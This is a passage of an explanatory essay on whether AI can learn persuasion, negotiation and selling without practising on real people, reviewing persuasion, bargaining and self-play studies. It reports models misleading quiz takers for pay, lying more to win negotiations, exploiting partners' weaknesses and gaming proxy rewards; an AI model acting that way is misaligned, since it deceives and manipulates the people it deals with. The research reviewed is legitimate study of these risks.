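# Can AI learn to persuade, negotiate, teach, sell and manage without practising on real people?

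## What would it mean for a skill to need live people?

Persuading, negotiating, teaching, selling and managing are human-facing skills, meaning that their success depends on how another person responds. A sales pitch, for example, works only if a customer buys. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made some of their fastest gains in programming and mathematics, where a machine can often check the answer within seconds, and researchers disagree about whether similar methods can produce a good negotiator or manager. Some think a system must practise on real people, while others expect text, recordings and simulation to be enough. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress, because a need for live people might slow a process in which AI systems otherwise build their own successors.

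O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, defines these skills by their effect on others. Its *Browse by Work Activities* defines selling or influencing as convincing people to buy something or otherwise change their minds or actions. Its *Soft Skills Custom List* includes noticing how others react and understanding why, an ability that all five skills draw on.

In June, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described experiments on persuasion in which almost 7,000 people took part in text conversations. The researchers studied whether those people changed their views on a policy issue or the amount they would give to charity. A buyer and a supplier who must settle a price and a delivery date are negotiating. Neither knows the worst terms the other would accept, and each learns something about them from every reply. A tutor who explains fractions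 has taught something if the pupil can later add a half and a third unaided. Selling can be as simple as a call from a telephone company to an existing customer. A supervisor who gives a struggling employee a new target is managing, though it may take weeks to find out whether the target helped.

### A sales call as a learning problem

The telephone call is the easiest of these to put in a form that a machine can learn from. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, did so for a large European telecommunications firm whose salespeople lost much of their time on calls that ended without a sale. Their system listens to a call and decides when to give up on it. At each moment the state of the problem is the transcript so far. A policy (the rule, usually a trained model, by which a system chooses its next action or utterance) reads the transcript and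 picks one of two actions, wait or quit. Waiting costs a little, since the salesperson could be talking to somebody else. A completed sale brings in its profit, and quitting before a sale brings in nothing. The best policy maximises

J = E[w₁ + w₂ + … + w₍τ₋₁₎ + q₍τ₎]

where w is the reward for each period of waiting (here a negative number), τ is the moment at which the policy quits or the call ends, q is the final reward, and E stands for the average over calls.

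As an invented example, suppose a sale is worth 60 euros and a minute of the salesperson's time costs 1.50 euros. If the transcript after one minute suggests a 1 in 100 chance of a sale, staying on the line is worth at most 60 cents. That is less than the cost of another minute, so the policy should end the call. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected gain is 6 euros and two more minutes cost 3 euros, so the policy should stay on the line.

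In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Language models get most of their knowledge from a different kind of training, next-word prediction. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones explains that next-word prediction favours "4" after "2 + 2" because many people have written it there, whereas reinforcement learning favours it because it is correct. For a sales agent, next-word prediction favours what a salesperson would probably say, and reinforcement learning favours what sells.

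Sales are rare, however, and each attempt needs a person to answer the phone, so developers look for quicker sources of reward. One is a reward model, a model trained to predict how people would rate or respond to an output. A firm could pay listeners to compare pairs of sales replies, train a reward model on their preferences, and let the policy practise against it without calling anyone. Another is a proxy reward, a quick, measurable signal used in place of the outcome that matters, such as a thumbs-up or the length of a sales call. The risk is Goodhart's law, which *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives in its usual wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A policy rewarded for longer calls may learn to keep customers talking rather than to sell.

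Even the sale may be a proxy, because a customer who felt misled can sign today and cancel in three months. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the outcome that shows whether it worked. For teaching and managing, it can be far longer than the conversation.

Manzoor and colleagues used 11,627 recorded calls to infer what the best decision would have been in hindsight, then trained a language model to imitate those decisions from the transcript alone. They chose this over reinforcement learning, which they describe as unstable and expensive with large language models. Their method depends on the model never speaking. When the model waits, the conversation continues as it would have anyway, so the recording already shows what waiting leads to. If the model also chose the words, an extension they leave to future work, the customer's next reply would depend on what the model had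 just said, but the recording contains only the reply to what the salesperson said.

### Where practice can come from

Written text is the cheapest source for language models to learn from, and the one they use most. It includes negotiation manuals, salespeople's memoirs and much advice for managers. Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, objects that most of this is commentary on the task rather than a record of anyone doing it. He compares using it to training a chess program on chess journalism instead of games. Hugh-Jones makes a related point using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but do not write down. He counts negotiation, sales and management among the skills that rely on it, but concedes that text can carry some of it, because a regular reader of an internet forum picks up a feel for customs that no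 post explains. The gap may be wider inside organisations. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's warning that much organisational knowledge is unwritten, so a system that only reads cannot learn it.

A system can also practise through self-play, against or with copies of itself. The chess program AlphaZero needed only four hours of such training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer. In chess the rules determine who wins, but a sale has no such rules. Two copies may also come to rely on a convention, such as driving on the left, which is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate and works only if the other party uses it too. For example, two copies of a sales agent might settle on "final offer" as the signal for one more discount, which would fail with a customer who takes the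 phrase literally.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one way to build and use one. The developers first train the simulator on real conversations between people and AI agents, and on tasks that test how well it imitates a person. They then freeze it. The agent talks to the frozen simulator turn by turn until the task ends, receives a reward for the task, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning may need a very large number of trial conversations, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that with simulation, people don't have to take part in every one. The drawback is a possible simulation gap, which is the difference between how a system performs with simulated people and with real ones.

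Offline learning uses a fixed set of data, such as recordings of real people, with no chance to try something new. It can therefore mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose salespeople offer discounts mostly to customers who are about to hang up. In the recordings, discounts then go together with lost sales, and a policy that learned from this pattern would stop offering them, even if each discount made a sale more likely. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data*, state that passive observation cannot in general determine the direction of causation without special assumptions about how the variables relate. An intervention can help because it sets a variable without regard to its usual causes. For example, the firm could toss a coin before each call and offer the discount on heads.

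That takes live interaction, an exchange with a real person who reacts to what the system does. The forum essay *human all too human superintelligence requires learning* lists two things a learner needs to go beyond what people can teach it, and live interaction offers both. One is exploration, the freedom to try a new strategy. The other is ground-truth feedback, a reliable sign of whether it worked.

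People who rate a model's outputs do not quite fit this definition. A rater judges a reply and moves on, without being persuaded or buying anything. So a model can learn a lot from human judgement and still have had little live practice at the skill.

### Three claims that share one sentence

"This skill needs live people" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

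The necessity claim is that a system cannot acquire the skill without live interaction, however much other practice it gets. Reed comes close to making this claim for most economically important tasks. He thinks the relevant data often does not exist, because buyers and voters reveal their preferences only when they face a real choice. Arguments from sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) do not persuade him, because even a very efficient learner needs some data.

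A more modest position, the checking claim, is that a system can learn the skill from other sources, but its developers need live people to perfect it or find out how good it is. If an agent sold to nine in ten simulated customers, its developers would still not know whether it would sell to nine in ten real customers or two. The amount of live interaction needed under this claim depends on how often developers have to check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which researchers develop new learning methods on digital tasks and test them on only a few real-world ones. Testing every revision of a sales agent on real customers would require much more live interaction.

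Under the cost claim, live people make a skill cheaper to learn but are not necessary. A developer could reach the same level of skill without them by spending more on computation, better simulators or larger collections of recordings, and a company in a hurry could choose to pay the extra.

Evidence against one of these claims doesn't always count against the others. If a sales agent trained without ever speaking to a customer goes on to outsell experienced staff, the necessity claim is false for that kind of selling. But this result doesn't count against the checking claim, because it took real customers to find out how good the agent was.

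### The bottleneck argument

The wider dispute concerns a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without much new hardware. If AI systems do the research, and each generation is better at it than the last, years of progress might fit into months. The bottleneck argument is a reason to doubt that:

1. Human-facing skill needs live interaction.
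2. Live interaction runs at human speed.
3. Automated AI improvement needs human-facing skill.
4. Therefore automated AI improvement can go no faster than human speed allows.

Reed's own argument reaches a different conclusion from the one above, which is about the speed of the cycle itself. He allows that AI research might become fully automatic but denies that the resulting AI would be good at everything else. On his view, the cycle could run fast and still produce poor negotiators.

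The evidence needed to refute premise 1 depends on which of the three claims it stands for. One clear case of a system that does well with real people after training only on other sources would refute the necessity claim. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between an AI forecaster and a computer scientist, Narayanan accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view that the outside world limits the pace of AI. Cotra adds that testing for transfer requires knowing what a system was trained on, which outsiders usually don't know.

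A less obvious challenge to premise 1 comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a model purely by imitation, on records of an expert who experimented with five linked variables, A to E, and then used the results to reach a goal. In the training records, D never influenced E. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The model, now able to intervene itself, found the link and came close to the best possible score, so it had learned how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. A sales agent might similarly learn from transcripts how good salespeople probe for an objection, and then probe each new customer. Dealing with a reluctant customer is much more complex than experimenting with five numerical variables, so the result is at most suggestive here. But if it carried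 over, the system would not need live people during training, only in use, when it would be dealing with them anyway.

Premise 2 is hard to doubt for a single conversation, since people read, speak and make up their minds at their own pace. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that people also adopt new technology at human speed, and that AI has used up the internet and must now learn by doing. The open question is how long a whole course of training takes. Ten thousand calls made at once take about as long as the longest one. Serial rounds, however, cannot overlap. Each round is a cycle of acting, waiting for outcomes and updating the policy, and it must finish before the next can build on it. To defeat the premise in the sense the argument requires, someone would have to show that a few short rounds are enough, either because many conversations can run in parallel or because sample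 efficiency is high. Human learning suggests that high efficiency is possible, at least for some skills. According to Transformer, a teenager needs around 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars.

Premise 3 would fail if AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and judge the results without having to win over, teach or manage anyone. Forethought notes that an AI company would use research skills in its own research, where it has unrestricted access and can study failures directly. Transformer reports that Reed counts coordinating dozens of parallel research agendas among the skills that AI research takes. Even if some steps involve people, they delay the whole process only when they lie on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the process takes. For example, a week of negotiation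 over a new data centre causes no delay if the experiments already under way will take two weeks.

The argument can also fail when all three premises are true, if "human-facing skill" means different things in the first and the third. Mastering negotiation might require live interaction, while automated research might require only ordinary competence in dealing with colleagues, which a system could have learned from text. The conclusion follows only if AI research requires a level of skill that can't be learned without live people.

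## How well do AI systems already persuade and negotiate with real people?

Several groups have tested commercial language models at persuasion and bargaining against crowd workers, business students, professional fundraisers and champion debaters, and the models won or drew most of these contests. If AI had to practise on real people to learn these skills, the models should have done poorly, because they learn mostly from text.

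*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes conflicting earlier studies, in which the models' messages were sometimes at least as persuasive as people's and sometimes less so. Differences in context explained much of the disagreement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) then compared seven newer models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, whereas earlier research had found no advantage. A skilled person should be harder to outperform, however, because an advertisement can't answer objections.

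### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited such people to persuade 6,923 members of the public in the four experiments that Import AI described, published as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between that persuader's partners and the control group.

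The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions by vote, earned £30 an hour to research them, and received a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. The best persuader in each of the three selected groups won £1,000.

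| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

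The AI moved people by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The canvassers' results fit poorly with the claim that learning to persuade requires practice on real people. They had talked to far more strangers than the debaters had, yet did slightly worse. But they work in fundraising, and arguing about policy by text may use little of what they know.

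Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether better practice would help people. They invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, and 43 came. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. This is close to the ground-truth feedback that a learning system would ideally get from live people. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each group was compared only with the AI in its own experiment. Each debater had held only about 20 earlier conversations with members of the public, so the result doesn't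 rule out gains from much more practice.

The fourth experiment tested fundraising, which was the canvassers' own job. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus, talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

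### Supplying facts or reading people?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and wait about as long before replying, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up. The 89% figure comes from comparing groups, and nobody varied the number of claims on its own, so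 the effect may be due to something else that changed with it. For example, slowing the AI also made people feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments fell by nearly twice as much.

If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the AI's lead about whether it can read people. It could recall more facts and type them faster, and a model can get both abilities without meeting anyone. But the result still counts against the claim that practice on real people is necessary, because the slowed AI was about as persuasive as the study's strongest human group, champion debaters who had been coached.

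The claim could still be true if reading people was of little use in this task, and the study has some evidence for this. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. A salesperson who has to work out why a customer is hesitating may depend much more on these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

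### When the listener has something to lose

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with money at stake, whereas people who discuss a policy in a survey lose nothing by changing their minds. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 paid crowd workers, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

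Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and a human partner's advice 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the partner was misleading them: they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and a human 35.4%. People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. This fell to 62.4% with a misleading human and 55.1% with a misleading Claude, so Claude reduced accuracy by about twice as much as a person did.

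The advantage did not hold for every model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was better than humans at misleading people, but not significantly more persuasive overall. This comparison is weaker because it reused the human results from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to either a human or the model.

Claude's lead also shrank over the ten questions. It began about 13 points ahead of the human partners and lost about a point with each question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the end. The decline was significant only where Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's efforts, their compliance on later questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, but it barely changed when the partner was human. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount what the model said, perhaps partly because its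 style was repetitive. Claude seems to have failed to keep people's trust, a problem that would be hard to observe in a 14-minute chat about one issue.

The AI's influence wore off over the following months, but no faster than a person's. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the original chat. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations with the same person, which are common in selling, teaching and managing.

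The setting helped the AI in other ways. Participants had signed up for a paid study and stayed for the conversation, whereas a voter or customer can close the window. They also didn't know their partner, so the experiments didn't test the AI against a friend or a family doctor. The conversations were in text, where a model can send hundreds of words at once. In speech, its extra facts would take time to say, and the other person could interrupt. A human face and voice might also help the human side, though recent research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages.

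### Bargaining with business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students at an American business school negotiate with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at the end of a negotiation course. They scored each deal by how the two sides divided the gains from it. If u is what a deal is worth to one side and b is what that side would get by walking away, then its surplus is s = u − b, and its share of the gains is

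p₁ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Suppose a seller will take no less than $300,000 for a building and a buyer will pay no more than $400,000. A sale gives them $100,000 of gains to divide. At a price of $340,000, the seller gets 40% of the gains and the buyer gets 60%.

That is almost exactly the average result of the first exercise, in which a student sold a property to GPT-5. Over the 68 negotiations in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains and the students 39.7%. Some versions of GPT-5 had extra software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round, but GPT-5 also took the larger share without it. GPT-5 was always the buyer, though, so the role may account for part of its lead.

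The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, and the students and GPT-5 took turns as the recruiter. Negotiators do better here if they find out what the other side cares about. A candidate who cares most about location, for example, might accept a lower salary to work in the right city. The students had just had a lesson on this kind of bargaining, and GPT-5 had its extra software. The students took 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.27). With 40 negotiations in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. Still, GPT-5 had a clear lead when price was the only issue and none when understanding the other side mattered more. This is roughly what one would expect if it were better at pressing a case than at understanding people.

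The students received course credit and a chance to win a cash lottery, rather than the sums they negotiated. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players trade coloured chips and keep their gains, but the AI serves as their adviser, coach or delegate, so the experiment mainly measures how much this help benefits them.

The negotiations were also one-off. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, models tended to take a larger share if they lied more than their opponent, and a smaller share if they had a better reputation score. A supplier who has to deal with the same buyer next year would have to weigh a bluff more carefully.

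### A prediction about persuasion

In 2025, before most of these results, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They argued that machines far outperform people only where a human limitation, such as speed, holds people back, as it does in chess. They thought skilled people were already close to the best possible performance at persuasion.

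The experiments with debaters count against this reasoning. The AI beat trained persuaders by a clear margin, apparently through speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is still partly defensible, because it was about people who could use simple automated tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which they acknowledge may have slowed the humans. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

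The prediction is about people acting against their own interest. A person who changes their mind about a policy has not done that, and neither, in any strong sense, has someone who gives 21 pence to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

The misleading quiz answers come closer, since they cost the listener money. The quiz takers believed something false while trying to serve their own interests, but many scams work that way. However, the human partners in that experiment were crowd workers with no particular training, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. Researchers could settle the matter by asking experienced sales staff and a model to talk people into swapping £20 for a gamble worth £10 on average. Until someone runs a test like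 that, the narrow prediction stands, though the argument for it is weaker than it was. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to the 2026 results.

### How much had the models already learned from people?

These models can't be said to have learned to persuade from text alone, because developers usually finish chat models by training them on human judgements of their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-5. Cotra's point that outsiders rarely know what went into a system applies to all nine models. The published experiments don't establish how many ratings each model learned from, whether any came from users in the middle of a conversation, or whether any rewarded a reply for changing someone's mind. Raters who prefer clear, confident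 and well-informed answers could make a model more persuasive without intending to.

The experimenters did not themselves train the models to persuade or bargain. They gave them written instructions and, in some of the negotiations, the extra planning software. But the instructions in the persuasion experiments were based partly on what had worked on real people, so researchers had in effect done some of the model's trial and error for it. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to concentrate on providing information because earlier experiments had found that this changed the most minds. For the donation experiment, they told it to describe what a gift would achieve because that had also worked on people before.

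The evidence goes against a strict necessity claim for short, text-based persuasion and, less strongly, for haggling over a price. This assumes that general training on human ratings doesn't count as live practice. The evidence is compatible with the checking claim, and more practice might improve the models further. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example transcripts, partly because the rest contain personal data and partly because conversations marked with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train more persuasive models.

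## What happens when agents practise on each other?

Self-play doesn't require waiting for people to reply, and it produced the strongest programs for chess and Go. Whether it can also produce a good negotiator depends largely on how much the two sides' interests conflict.

### Why self-play works in chess

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. Then

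v = maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y)

The middle expression is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The last is the lowest limit the second player can put on the first player's payoff. Two policies that achieve these amounts form an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing policy alone. In self-play, each copy exposes weaknesses in the other, and training corrects them. Some versions of this procedure provably reach an equilibrium, given enough computing power.

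In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each option at random a third of the time. It draws on average against a champion, a beginner or somebody who always plays rock, without using any information about them. A policy that always played paper would win more against the last of these.

A mistake by the other player can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it when the two share a score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the competitive one, an agent makes a move that should earn it 3 points, the person responds badly, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent makes the move that would earn both players 8 points if the person did their part, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1.

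### Left or right?

Even without making mistakes, players with a shared goal can fail because they use different conventions. Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking. Both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to always choose left, and another for both to always choose right.

An agent that practises with a copy of itself soon settles on one side and scores 1. Nothing in the game favours either side, so chance decides which one the agent settles on. If two teams train agents independently, there is a 50% chance that their agents have settled on the same side, so their average score when paired is 0.5.

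Now suppose people choose left 90% of the time. An agent that settled on right will match them only 10% of the time, so it scores 0.1. More self-play can't help, because the agent already has a perfect score in training, and nothing in self-play shows it that people usually choose left.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent and its own copy | 1 |
| Two independently trained agents | 0.5 |
| Agent that always goes right, with people | 0.1 |
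| Agent that copies people's 90:10 split, with people | 0.82 |
| Agent that always goes left, with people | 0.9 |

Most human-facing skills fall between chess and this game. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both lose if the talks collapse, and they must understand words the same way.

The board game Diplomacy has a similar mixture, since its seven players compete for territory but need allies to win it. A program called DORA learned the game by self-play, without human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman at a two-player zero-sum version. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with other players.

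### Negotiators that drifted from English

Language is itself a set of conventions, and self-play can change them. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of crowd workers negotiate over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither knew how the other valued them, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a small language model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model bargain harder, having it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarding it with the points it won.

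When Lewis and colleagues updated both copies of the model, the conversations diverged from human language. The copies were rewarded for reaching good deals with each other, which doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings. The paper mentions the drift in one sentence and gives no measurements.

They remedied this by freezing one copy and training only the other, over 4,086 simulated conversations. They also gave it one update on the human conversations for every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the language usable, but the bargaining gains did not carry over well to people.

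| Partner | Points before practice | Points after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 5.4 | 7.1 | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| People | 4.7 | 4.3 | 76.5% | 67.3% |

The models trained or programmed to maximise points tended to repeat the same demand in slightly different words. This worked on the frozen copy, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The human partners' average also fell, from 5.8 points to 5.0, so the trained model lost by less than before. But it narrowed the gap by losing deals, which would not be much of an improvement in a sales agent.

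A version that also planned each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation reached a deal with only 57.2% of people. It often said "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the recordings, where "I agree" usually came near the end and few people went on negotiating after it. The model's simulations could therefore predict that its counter-offer would succeed. Freezing the partner had kept the model's messages in English, but the model could still exploit the partner's weaknesses.

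### Secret signals in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to help each other play the cards in the right order. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with. When they paired agents from separate training runs, the average fell to 2.52. In one such pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

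Their remedy, other-play, uses the fact that the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. If somebody swapped red and blue throughout the deck, the game would be the same. During training, the software shuffles the colour names separately for each player. A private code such as "red means discard" then stops working, and the agent has to find signals that survive the shuffling. If J is the average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling, the two methods maximise

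self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

other-play: E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two strangers score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so it scores 1 point with a copy of itself but averages about 0.11 with an independently trained agent. An agent trained by other-play chooses the tenth, because it is the only lever a stranger can single out.

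Other-play raised the average score when separately trained Hanabi agents played together from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

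The self-play agent in this test had averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Neither average was much use for predicting how it would do with people, which supports the claim about checking.

Agents trained with other-play also can't learn a convention that people happen to have. In the left-right game, shuffling the labels makes the two sides indistinguishable, so an agent can't learn to choose the side that most people prefer.

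### Cooking with strangers

An obvious way for an agent to learn human conventions is to practise with a model that imitates people. Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this model as its partner.

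Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than both agents trained only with other agents. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. The self-play agents adapted poorly. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

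The human model helped less with real people than it had in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because real people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the simulated people could not do. A customer might similarly learn to tolerate an awkward sales agent, but could also hang up.

They considered another explanation for the main result but thought it unlikely. The human model behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with it may have helped by exposing the learning agent to more varied situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that variety alone could help a great deal.

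In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points. They saved three copies of each: one untrained, one about halfway to its final score and one fully trained. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent to cooperate with whichever one it met. These partners differed in their conventions because they had trained separately, and in skill because some had not finished training.

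The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than any others, including teams whose agent had practised with a model of a human player. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. One participant noticed that some partners moved out of the way while others got stuck.

The new agent had to train with less skilled partners, as well as fully trained ones, to work well with a model that imitated people. Together they delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. This makes sense if people are hard to work with largely because they are slower and less predictable than a trained agent.

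This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without any data about them, let alone live practice. The comparison with the human-data agent is less decisive, because that agent's model of people was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and set aside half of the data for testing. An agent trained with a better model of people might have won.

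The method is also unlikely to extend to conversation. There are only so many sensible ways to move around a small kitchen, and 32 agents may cover most of them. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. Strouse and colleagues accept that more complex games might need an unrealistic number of partners.

They also warn that their method depends on a reward that matches what people want. In an example of a mismatch from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but an agent trained by Strouse's method adds onions anyway and ruins the soup. All of the agent's training partners had been trying to maximise the same score. The paper's solution is to include partners with other preferences, though somebody then has to think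 of the preferences real people might have.

Others have tried to make the partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. The evidence for that lead was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

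*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that relies less on having met the right partner beforehand. The agent coordinates "in context", adapting to what its partner has done so far without further training. This study also used human participants, who played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. Like the model that learned to experiment from an expert's records, such an agent might need people only once it was in use.

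### Staying close to human play

In Diplomacy, researchers have combined self-play with recordings of people. Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent called Diplodocus for a version of the game without conversation, in which players can signal their intentions only by how they move. They first trained a policy, τ, to imitate human games. During self-play, the agent then maximised its payoff minus a penalty for departing from τ:

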